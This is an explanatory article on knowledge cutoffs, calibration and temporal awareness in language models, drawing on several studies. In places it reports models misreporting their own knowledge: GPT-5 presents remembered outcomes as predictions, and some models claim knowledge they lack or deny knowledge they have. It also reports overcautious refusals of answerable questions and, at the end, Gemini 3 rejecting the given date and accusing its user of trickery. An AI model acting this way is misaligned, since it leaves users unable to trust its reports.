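# How AI models judge their own claims when the world has changed since training

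## What does self-evaluation mean when facts can change?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Its developer trains it on an enormous collection of writing, and the training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, its weights, until the predictions are good. By the end the weights hold a good deal of information about the world: which drugs interact, who painted what, who runs which country. Built-in knowledge is whatever a model can state from its weights alone, without a search or a document to read. (Research papers call it parametric knowledge.)

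A model's weights stop changing when training ends, but people use the model for months or years afterward. Every model therefore has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. If a user asks about a later event, the model has no record of it but may well answer anyway.

Self-evaluation is any procedure that uses a model's own judgment, or a signal read from the model, to assess whether its claim is true. Models produce claims much faster than people can check them, so a usable sign of doubt would help people choose which claims to check. Researchers usually test self-evaluation on questions with fixed answers, such as who wrote a given novel. But an answer about who holds an office can be right on the day training ends and wrong a month later, even though the model has not changed.

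### How old the knowledge is

Developers publish the cutoff dates of their models' training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a specification page for one of the company's large models, lists a cutoff of June 2026, a release date of September 1, 2026, and a retirement date no earlier than September 1, 2027. For the previous model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's entry in Amazon's cloud catalog, lists a launch date of September 8. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists a cutoff of March 2026, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists a release date of September 2.

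| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Age of knowledge at release | Age at earliest retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 months | 14 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 4 months | 16 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 8, 2026 | 4 months | 16 months (on Amazon's cloud) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | September 2, 2026 | 5 months | no date found |

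The ages are whole months, counted from the last day of the cutoff month. The final column is a minimum, since a company can keep a model running longer than it promised. A newer model does not necessarily have a later cutoff. Claude Fable 5.2 has since succeeded Fable 5.1, but Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same June 2026 cutoff for it.

A single date also makes the cutoff look sharper than it is. Google DeepMind warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash has updated information in some domains, but that in others its knowledge may stop at January 2025, 19 months before release. Anthropic lists a knowledge cutoff of February 2025 for its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, but the training data ran to July 2025, according to Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* Both dates can be right, because people go on writing about an event for years, and the data therefore probably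 contains little about the last months before a cutoff. A test of what a model can recall may then give an earlier date than the developer states.

Many current models, including GPT-6 Astra, can search the web, and searching corrects most outdated answers. But something has to trigger the search, and when a model states an outdated answer with full confidence, nobody has a reason to look it up.

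### One question, three answers

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model whose cutoff they took to be September 2022, who governed Pennsylvania in 2024. The correct answer was Josh Shapiro, who took office in January 2023, but the model named Tom Wolf. Wolf was governor at the cutoff, so this answer is outdated, meaning that it was once true and no longer is. John Fetterman, who was Wolf's lieutenant governor but never governor, would have been a fabricated answer, one that was never true.

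A grader who marks answers only as right or wrong would mark both Wolf and Fetterman wrong and miss a useful difference between them. A model that names Wolf has learned an answer that used to be correct and needs a more recent source. A model that names Fetterman may not know the subject at all, so anything else it has just written about Pennsylvania politics should be checked too.

To tell outdated answers from fabricated ones, Elbadry and colleagues checked each answer against the list of past holders in Wikidata, a public database with start and end dates for many offices. Some outdated answers were already out of date at the model's training cutoff. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the same model named Thomas Tuchel, who had left before September 2022; the correct answer was Luis Enrique. The check is less reliable for detecting fabrication. A name missing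 from the list may be invented, but the list may also be incomplete, or the matching program may have missed a variant spelling.

Their definition of a changed fact is worth having exactly. Write *a*(*f*, *t*) for the correct answer to question *f* at time *t*. The fact has changed, for a given model, if

*a*(*f*, cutoff) ≠ *a*(*f*, today).

This formula does not include the model's answer. A fact can change without the model ever having learned the old version, and a model can give an outdated name for a fact that has not changed since its cutoff. The formula also shows why dates matter. Claims become outdated when they implicitly refer to the present, so "Wolf was governor in 2021" will always be true because it states the year.

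### Changed, changing and disputed

The correct answer to "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?" changed on a known date. The new answer is undisputed, and anyone with a current source can find it. A model should look it up and state it without hedging, instead of giving the old name.

Some facts are still changing when a model is asked about them, such as the vote count on election night, the death toll in the days after an earthquake, or the price of a share. A model can look up the latest figure, but that figure will soon be out of date. A sensible answer gives the figure with its time and source, and anyone about to act on it should check it again first.

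Informed people disagree about some claims. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) audited the answer key of a trivia test and removed a question about where French fries come from because its answer is disputed. That is reasonable when building a test, but a model in conversation can't discard the question, and a search will mostly turn up more of the disagreement. The model can explain the main positions and the basis for each, and say which one the evidence favors, if any.

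A model that mistakes a dispute for a changed fact will treat the newest article as definitive, while one that makes the opposite error will present Wolf and Shapiro as competing views. A disputed claim can also become a settled one, as when a court ruling decides a contested election and leaves older models with an outdated answer.

### Ways of judging a claim

The most direct way to learn how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it for a confidence between 0 and 100 percent along with the answer. This method works with any model, including commercial ones whose internals are hidden. But the stated confidence is generated text, and it changes with the wording of the request. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed, asked for the confidence again in equivalent words, and found that it crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4 and 9 percent of the answers.

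Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from token probabilities, without asking the model how sure it is. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. After "The governor of Pennsylvania is Tom", an old model might give "Wolf" a probability of 0.95. A high probability suggests confidence, but it also depends on wording, because the model divides probability among phrasings that make the same claim, such as "Tom Wolf" and "Governor Wolf".

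Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and compare the answers. Self-consistency treats the most common answer, or the degree of agreement, as a sign of truth. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how widely they spread across the groups. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the groups, and a low value suggests confidence. Nine answers naming Wolf and one naming Shapiro give about 0.33, while ten different names would give about 2.3.

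In self-criticism, a model reviews its own answer in a second pass, either to find mistakes or to judge whether the answer is true. One version, P(True), asks the model for the probability that the answer is correct. The second pass can catch errors in reasoning, but it adds no information from after the training cutoff because it uses the same weights that produced the answer.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a question from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes the question. To train a probe, researchers need access to these activations and a set of labeled examples, often thousands of questions for which they already know the right prediction. They choose what the probe predicts, such as whether an answer is correct or, as in the work of Elbadry and colleagues, whether the fact has changed since the training cutoff.

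### Two ways to score a judge

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the claims it gives 80 percent confidence are true. Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It gives ten answers 60 percent confidence, and six are right, so that group is perfectly calibrated. It gives the other ten 90 percent confidence, and eight are right, so it is overconfident by 10 percentage points on that group. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size, is 5 percentage points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

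AUROC instead measures how well a score separates two kinds of cases. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.5. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

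A signal can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every confidence in the last example would leave the AUROC at 0.83 but ruin the calibration. Meyer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave the same 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. DeepSeek's P(True) separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.920, but it averaged 0.776 when 90.9% of the answers were right. Stated confidence did well on both measures, with AUROCs of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet and calibration errors of about 3 and 5 points. Agreement among samples separated answers least well, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, partly because all three further samples agreed with the wrong answer in six of the 17 errors. These figures are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors, but they suggest that a recent model's stated confidence on ordinary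 trivia helps predict whether its answer is right.

### Calibrated for which day?

Meyer and colleagues add that their results do not cover claims whose truth changes over time. This limitation extends beyond their experiment, because measuring calibration requires someone to mark the answers. For example, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects, without letting it look anything up, and marked each answer as right, wrong or declined. Any test of this form needs an answer key, which contains the answers that were true when someone wrote it.

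Imagine 100 questions about who holds various offices. A model answers each with 90 percent confidence, and on the day of its cutoff 90 answers are right. Its calibration is perfect. Sixteen months later a fifth of the offices have changed hands, and the model gives exactly the same answers with exactly the same confidence. Now about 72 are right. In general, if *c* is the confidence of a model that was calibrated at its cutoff, and *h* is the share of the facts that have changed since, then

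accuracy today ≈ *c*(1 − *h*),

provided that the changes fall evenly on the questions it had right and the ones it had wrong, and leaving aside the odd wrong answer that comes true. The model is overconfident by *ch*, here 18 points. If the tester reuses the old answer key, the shortfall never shows up at all.

The developer could have the model lower every confidence from 90 to 72 percent. That would restore calibration on average, but it would not help users decide which answers to check, because all 100 answers would still have the same confidence and the AUROC would be 0.5. Users need lower confidence on the answers about offices that have changed hands.

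Existing signals do not seem to identify which facts have changed. Elbadry and colleagues tested six small open models, with cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024, on questions about heads of government, team coaches, chairs and owners. Methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency picked out the changed facts with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.56, which is close to guessing. A probe the researchers trained to detect change reached 0.80 to 0.93. These models are much weaker than current ones, so the exact figures may not carry over. The results are consistent with the scores above 0.9 that Meyer and colleagues found for stated confidence, because those scores measured how well it separates right answers from wrong ones on trivia whose answers don't change.

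A plausible reason is that confidence mostly reflects how firmly the training data supports an answer. By September 2022 Wolf had been governor for more than seven years, and news from those years named him repeatedly, so high confidence in his name was reasonable. Judging how likely he was to be governor in 2024 also requires knowing how often governorships change hands and how long ago the training data ended, neither of which is in that record.

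## How quickly does a model's knowledge go out of date?

The rate depends on the task. A model whose training data ended a year or two ago predicts new text somewhat worse than a model trained on current data would. Performance can drop much more on questions about recent events, where some models answer less than a third as many correctly without a search engine as with one. Researchers call a model's performance on material from after its training period temporal generalization.

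### Predicting later text

The early studies mostly measured how well a model predicts the next word. Their yardstick is perplexity, which for a text of *N* words is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to word *i* before seeing it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words. Lower is better.

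Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained small language models on two equally large sets of text and tested them on the same documents from 2018 and 2019. In the time-stratified setup, the training text ended in September 2017. In the control setup, it included different documents from 2018 and 2019, along with older ones. Because the test documents were the same in both setups, their difficulty cannot explain the difference in results.

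| Test documents | Control | Time-stratified | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, smaller collection | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News, larger collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The increase was greatest for the larger news collection, probably because 35 percent of the control model's training text there came from the test years, compared with 6 percent in the smaller collection. A 16 percent increase means that the typical probability of the correct word fell from about 5.4 to 4.7 percent, not that there were 16 percent more false statements.

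The gap widened over the two test years. To see whether it would keep widening, Lazaridou and colleagues moved the training period back in six-month steps, as far as September 2012, and trained a model on each of the 11 resulting sets. Perplexity on the 2018 and 2019 documents kept rising as the training period moved further back. A model with 60 percent more weights had lower perplexity, but its perplexity rose just as fast over time, and by late 2019 it was higher than the smaller control model's.

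*TimeLMs* (Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern on Twitter. Pseudo-perplexity, a variant of perplexity that rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, was almost 10 percent higher on tweets posted a year after the model's training data ended, and up to 13.68 percent higher after nearly two years.

A recent experiment has the same result for web text in general. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small model on each year's web pages and tested every model on every year. Write *L*(*s*, *t*) for the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of a model trained on year *s* and tested on year *t*. They computed the excess loss,

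Δ*L*(*s*, *t*) = *L*(*s*, *t*) − *L*(*t*, *t*),

so that a year with difficult text would not count against the older model. The excess grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test, and it grew faster when the test text was the later of the two. A likely reason is that people in 2020 still wrote about 2015, while nobody in 2015 could write about the events of 2020.

### A jump at the cutoff

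The change can be much more sudden for questions about particular events, because a model cannot have learned an outcome that came after its training data. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events whose outcomes were already known. Each model gave a probability *p* that the event would happen. The researchers graded it with the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25.

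The error jumped at each model's own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and about 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in January 2025. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 are a useful test because they fall after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek's. GPT-5.1's error on them was 0.204 and DeepSeek's was 0.136, although the two did about equally well on events that neither could have known about (0.21 and 0.23).

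Human forecasters found the questions from before all the models' cutoffs about as hard as those from after them. In the first two weeks after each question opened, the Metaculus community scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. The models averaged 0.11 and 0.24, so their advantage on the earlier set must have come mostly from having learned the outcomes.

The size of the jump is less certain than its location. Li and colleagues were testing whether a model can set aside what it knows, so the prompts for these curves included an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023. That instruction made the models worse on events they had learned about, so the jump would probably be larger without it.

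The jump shows how much worse models do when they haven't seen an outcome, not how often they give outdated answers. A model that has never seen the result of an election has no old result to repeat, so it can only forecast. Tests such as *LLMLagBench* (2025) can use a drop in accuracy to locate a cutoff for the same reason: models do worse on events they haven't seen.

### When medical advice changes

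Medical guidelines are more like the example of the governor of Pennsylvania. When a medical society revises its advice, the old recommendation stays in the training data, often in many copies.

In 2025, *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* compared several generations of GPT and LLaMA models on 363 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered treatment advice that differed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of a COVID-19 guideline. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose cutoffs came before the June 2023 version, did significantly worse than models with later cutoffs. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B scored above 90 percent.

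The paper attributes the improvement to fresher data. That is plausible, but the newer models were also more capable in general. Questions about advice that stayed the same in both versions would help separate the two explanations. If the older models did well on those questions, fresher data would be the better explanation.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 questions written from successive versions of many guidelines, and grouped the results by the year of the newer version. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. The researchers suggest this is because established guidelines have had more time to collect citations.

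These results can both be right. COVID-19 treatment was discussed very heavily, so training data from after June 2023 probably included the new advice many times. A revision to an obscure guideline may barely appear in the training data, even if it was published a year before the cutoff. A model's knowledge of specialist subjects may therefore be considerably older than its stated cutoff suggests.

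### Questions from the news

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, used language models to turn news articles from January 2020 to December 2024 into 31,510 questions. The collection, Daily Oracle, is still growing as new articles are published. The table gives accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25 percent.

| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
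|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 77% | 78% | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 71% | 71% | 67% | 56% | 52% |
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | 52% | 54% | 51% | 48% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | July 2024 | 48% | 51% | 47% | 45% | 43% |

GPT-4's largest loss came in the year of its cutoff. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost eight points between 2021 and 2023, when all the events were inside its training period. As with the guidelines, the training data may cover recent events thinly. A small part of the decline may also come from models rightly refusing to predict the future, which Dai and colleagues marked as a wrong answer.

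Better models do not necessarily go out of date more slowly. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) summarizes tests on FreshBench, another collection of dated questions, in which newer models often declined faster after release. Dai and colleagues caution that FreshBench is small and covers a short period. The table suggests that weaker models decline less because they have less to lose. Gemma-2-2B lost only five points, but it started from a much lower score.

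*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) replaces its questions every quarter. One release included 200 deliberately difficult questions about events of November and December 2025. Without a search engine, GPT-5.2 answered 21.5 percent correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 20.5 percent. With up to five searches and five page visits, they reached 74.0 and 60.5 percent, so most of the questions were answerable.

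Even the 21.5 percent overstates what GPT-5.2 knew about those events, because a model can guess correctly about events after its cutoff. When asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock, GPT-5.2 and several other models correctly named the CIA. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to inference from the agency's history of covert operations abroad.

### Changed facts, new names, harder questions

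A falling score has at least three possible causes. Some facts may have changed since training, so answers that used to be right are now wrong. Some questions may involve names or words that hardly existed when training ended. Later questions may also be harder, in which case newer training data would not help.

To isolate changed facts, a tester needs to know both the old answer and the new one. Guan and colleagues gave every question a current option, an outdated one, two that matched neither version of the guideline, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7 percent of the time, the outdated advice 15.1 percent, and one of the other two medical options 2.9 percent. When it picked wrong advice, it picked the outdated advice about five times in six. For Llama-3.1-8B the figure was under two in three, which suggests that a larger share of the smaller model's errors did not come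 from outdated knowledge.

Lazaridou and colleagues picked out 287 new words that were common in the test documents but rare or absent in the training text, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. The model's perplexity was 110 on these words, against 22 on all words. It was 695 the first time a new word appeared in a document. The second time, it was 76 if the first appearance was still in the model's context and 2,719 if it was not. Any word is easier to predict once it has appeared, so the drop from 695 to 76 is not entirely specific to new words, but it shows how much a model can gain from a text that contains the new word.

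They also gave two models news articles from 2009 along with questions about them. One model's training data ended in 2008 and the other's in 2009, and the two models did equally well. When Dai and colleagues supplied the article behind each question, accuracy rose to around 90 percent for the better models, but most models still did worse on later articles. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the models' outdated grasp of the language. The later articles could also be harder, and only testing a more recently trained model on the same articles would show which explanation is right.

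The text given to a model also has to be current. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked models who held various positions at the end of 2024. GPT-4o's score fell from 71 to 62 percent when they added a paragraph about a former holder to the question.

A model may also mistake something real for an invention because its name is new. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well models check academic citations. Four of them, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged real citations as fake at rates 35 to 62 percentage points higher when the papers were recent.

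When a model scores lower on newer questions, the easiest cause to overlook is that those questions are harder. One check is to give the same questions to people, or to two models with different cutoffs, as Li and colleagues did. Another is to use problems whose answers do not depend on the news. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on riddles, ciphers and logic puzzles posted online since 2014. The puzzles from May and June 2026 came after the stated cutoffs of six of the models. Outdated facts could hardly explain a lower score on those puzzles, but Sharma and colleagues warn that it would be hard to tell whether the newest puzzles were harder or the models had seen the older ones during training. The main test also included only 56 of the newest puzzles.

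Thomas and colleagues found that two GPT-5.6 models did better on later news questions in a set that ends in 2020, and worse on later papers in a task about scientific citations. The news questions all predate the models' cutoffs, so outdated knowledge can't explain that trend. A change in accuracy by year is weak evidence that a model's knowledge is going out of date unless the tester has checked whether the questions differ in difficulty from year to year.

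### From an average to a single claim

Even a clean measurement of how quickly a model's knowledge ages would be little help in judging any one claim. In the earlier example of 100 questions about office-holders, a fifth of the offices changed hands, and the answers about the rest were as accurate as before.

An average also records only the net change. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, gave six small open models extra training on web pages from after their cutoffs. On true-or-false questions about earlier news, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B barely moved, falling by 0.3 points. But 8.2 percent of its answers had gone from wrong to right and 8.5 percent from right to wrong. One answer in six had changed, and the average hid nearly all of it. (With only two possible answers, some of those changes were probably luck.)

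Averages for narrower groups of questions are more useful. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 without a search engine correctly answered 72 percent of the questions in FreshQA, which mixes stable and changing facts. It correctly answered 47 percent of the 154 fast-changing questions, which implies about 81 percent on the rest. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) also reports lower accuracy on questions whose answers change more often.

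But a model may also score low on a group because it never learned the facts. Zhu and colleagues asked who held a position, or which team an athlete played for, during a stated period in the past, so the correct answers never change. Models averaged about 80 percent on heads of state, 56 on companies, 43 on athletes and 26 on organizations, probably because public sources record much less about the last three. So if a model names the wrong head of a small organization, a more recent cutoff might not have helped.

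## Does a model know the date and the limits of its knowledge?

To judge whether an answer may be out of date, a model needs a rough idea of when its knowledge ends, what today's date is, and how often the true answer to that kind of question changes. It could then work out that a governor's name from 16 months ago is probably still right, while a football coach's may well not be. The evidence suggests that models are unreliable about both today's date and when their knowledge ends. A model may also state an old fact even though it has learned the newer one.

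### What a stated cutoff promises

Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers start to become unreliable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a model may know about events after its stated cutoff. The date may cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Developers then train the model further on example answers and people's preferences, and some of that material can be newer.

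The researchers asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a line telling the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. The model may have guessed, because in October newspapers were already discussing a November visit.

Errors in the other direction are often larger, because a model may know little about the last year or more before its stated cutoff. *LLMLagBench*, by researchers at the University of Lodz, tests where a model's knowledge actually ends. The researchers used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from news stories published between 2021 and 2025, then checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the event, about seven for each week. They discarded questions with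 predictable answers, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. The same language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one.

The researchers put the scores in order of event date and ran an algorithm called PELT, which looks for changepoints, the dates where the average score shifts. In a common version, the algorithm cuts the series into segments so as to minimize

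Σ (score − segment mean)² + *β* × (number of cuts).

Suppose six answers in a row score 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0. Without a cut, the mean is 1 and the squared deviations from it sum to 6. With a cut in the middle, each half has its own mean and the sum falls to 0, so the algorithm makes the cut if the penalty *β* is below 6. The penalty keeps the algorithm from cutting at every lucky guess, and the user doesn't have to set the number of cuts in advance.

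| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured changepoints | Refusals after the last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
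| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

Asking a model for its cutoff is a poor way to find it. Five of these six models named a date earlier than the developer's, and GPT-OSS-120B was off by almost three years. A plausible reason is that a model learns about language models from text written before it existed. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, which was the stated cutoff of the much older GPT-3.5.

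### Partial cutoffs

Claude Sonnet 4's results fall into three periods, separated by two changepoints. Its average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterward. The Lodz researchers suggest that such a model may have been trained first on data up to early 2023, and then in later rounds on a thinner selection of newer text. If so, the developer's single date doesn't show a decline that began almost two years earlier.

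There is some reason to doubt this explanation. Eleven of the models, from nine companies, have their first changepoint in the same two weeks of February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a round of training at the same time. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the public web data that all the companies use may have changed. The later changepoints differ more from model to model, so they are better evidence about individual models.

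A model's knowledge also ends at different dates for different subjects. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model, has a stated cutoff of December 2023, and the last changepoint in its answers about the news is in September 2023. But when Qian, Wang and colleagues tested the same model on monthly US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), its accuracy fell to chance for data from after mid-2021. The training data probably contains little about such figures, as it does about revisions to obscure medical guidelines.

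In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) report two dates for the end of each model's knowledge. Their test has 200 financial questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fit each model's monthly accuracy with a line that stays at a high level, declines steadily and then stays at a low level. The two dates are the last month before the decline and the first month at the low level. Some models' knowledge ends within a month or so on this measure, while for others the dates are hard to determine. A range is better than a single date for judging a claim, because the model may or may not have learned facts from the months of decline.

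### Refusing is not the same as knowing

The last column of the table shows how often each model declined to answer questions about events after its last changepoint. Across all the models tested, the rate ranged from 13 percent for Gemma 3 4B to 99 percent for models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model had instructions to write "I don't know" if it didn't know, so Gemma 3 4B was mostly making up answers. Larger models generally declined more often, but size can't fully explain the differences, because GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32 percent of the time. Developers also train some models to decline questions about events after a declared date.

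A high refusal rate does not show that a model can tell what it knows. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined 29 percent of the questions from before February 2023, the period it knew best. Questions about recent events are easy to recognize as recent, but when the Lodz researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action, nothing in the question suggested a date. The model answered from older, less protective US standards and did not mention that the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024.

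Qian and colleagues tested whether models know which facts they know. They collected 2,226 dated US facts and asked about each in several ways. In one version, the model picked a value from a short list. In another, it picked a value and either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value". To make sure that right answers reflected memory, they measured accuracy only on questions where repeating last month's figure would be wrong, and they adjusted for how often the Federal Reserve leaves rates unchanged. With these controls, guessing would score about 27 percent.

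GPT-5 picked the right value 76 percent of the time but claimed to know only 38 percent of the facts. Among the facts it said it did not know, it was right about 75 percent of those from the period its knowledge covers and 33 percent of those from later, which is not much better than guessing. So its denials are a poor guide to whether it has the answer. Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite error by claiming to know facts from as late as early 2023, seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

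An overcautious model is a nuisance, and one that claims knowledge it doesn't have is worse. Both misreport where their knowledge ends, which makes their reports unreliable for deciding whether to look something up.

### Two senses of the current year

A model's idea of the present has two parts, and van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured them separately. One part lies in grammar. After the words "In 1960 there", a model will most likely continue with "was", and after "In 2040 there" with "will". The researchers ran through the years in order and compared the probabilities of past and present or future verbs. What they call the associative current year is the first year *y* for which

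*p*(was or were | *y*) < *p*(is, are or will | *y*).

The tense test was run on 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. The crossover year missed the real end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months. It was right for four models, one year off for seven and two years off for two. An older method, which looks for the month whose documents a model predicts best, missed by an average of 2.71 years. Adding the name of a month to the phrase reduced the tense test's average error only slightly, to nine months, and more than half of that error came from one model, OLMo2-7B, for which the test gave January 2029.

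Tense works well as a clue because it appears throughout the training text. OLMo2's developer trained it in two stages and published the data. Phrases such as "In 2015 there was" changed to "there is" or "there will" at 2020 in a sample from the first stage, and at 2024 in a sample from the second. In the two OLMo2 models the researchers tested, the change also moved later, from 2021 and 2022 after the first stage to 2023 and 2024 after the second.

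The other part is what a model says when someone asks it the year, which van Adrichem and colleagues call the declarative current year. Before any later training, OLMo2-1B's answers to ten wordings of the question averaged 2011, with a spread of 15 years. After fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on example requests and responses, it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers shifted every year in the fine-tuning examples by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted by almost exactly the same amount.

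OLMo2-1B's training data did end in 2023, but that year was a bad guess about the present. People only use a model after its training ends, so a model without a clock should guess a date well after its cutoff. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has a cutoff of June 2026 and at least a year of service from September 1. If people use it evenly over that year, the average conversation happens about eight months after the cutoff, and the best single guess for the year is 2027, even though none of its training data comes from then.

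### Telling a model the date

The obvious remedy is to tell the model the date, and many companies do so in the system prompt, the text it receives before the user's first message. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on OLMo2-1B with every year from 1900 to 2250. After fine-tuning with a dated system prompt, the model stated the given year in 94.6 percent of cases, but the tense test gave that year in only 1.7 percent.

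They also tried fine-tuning on shifted years and editing the weights directly. The table shows three of the eight target years they used to compare the methods. In each cell, the first year is the model's answer to the direct question and the second comes from the tense test.

| Method | Target 2017 | Target 2029 | Target 2058 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the system prompt | 2017 / 2020 | 2029 / 2029 | 2058 / 2030 |
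| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 2017 / 2020 | 2030 / 2029 | 2058 / 2050 |
| Weight edit aimed at the direct answer | 2017 / 2022 | 2029 / 2022 | 2058 / 2022 |
| Weight edit aimed at tense | 2022 / 2017 | 2023 / 2029 | 2023 / 2060 |

Each weight edit moved the year it targeted and barely changed the other. This fits with the researchers' finding that a single direction in the activations of a larger version of the model controlled the choice of tense. Swapping in the value from another year could flip the tense. They found no comparable mechanism behind the direct answer, where the parts of the network that mattered changed with the wording of the question.

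The 1.7 percent figure makes the problem look worse than it would usually be in practice, since a model rarely needs to accept a year as distant as 2223. A deployed model has to move forward by one to three years, and with a target of 2029 the system prompt brought both years into line. But the tense year stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the prompt, so the match at 2029 may be partly luck. Among newer models, a dated prompt moved the tense year to the target in 53 percent of cases for Qwen3.5-27B, 1 percent for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, and under 40 percent for every other model. Nobody has published the same test on the largest commercial models.

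Giving a model a date can also change what it claims to know without changing what it knows. Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the last day of the month before each fact. The share of facts it claimed to already know fell from 39 percent to 1 percent, but its accuracy barely changed, so it was presenting remembered outcomes as predictions.

### Models that disbelieve the date

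Some models even reject the date they are given. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a day's early access to Gemini 3, then Google's newest model. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model would not accept that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model accused Karpathy of trickery. Its pretraining data ran only through 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. Once it had live information, it accepted the date and apologized.

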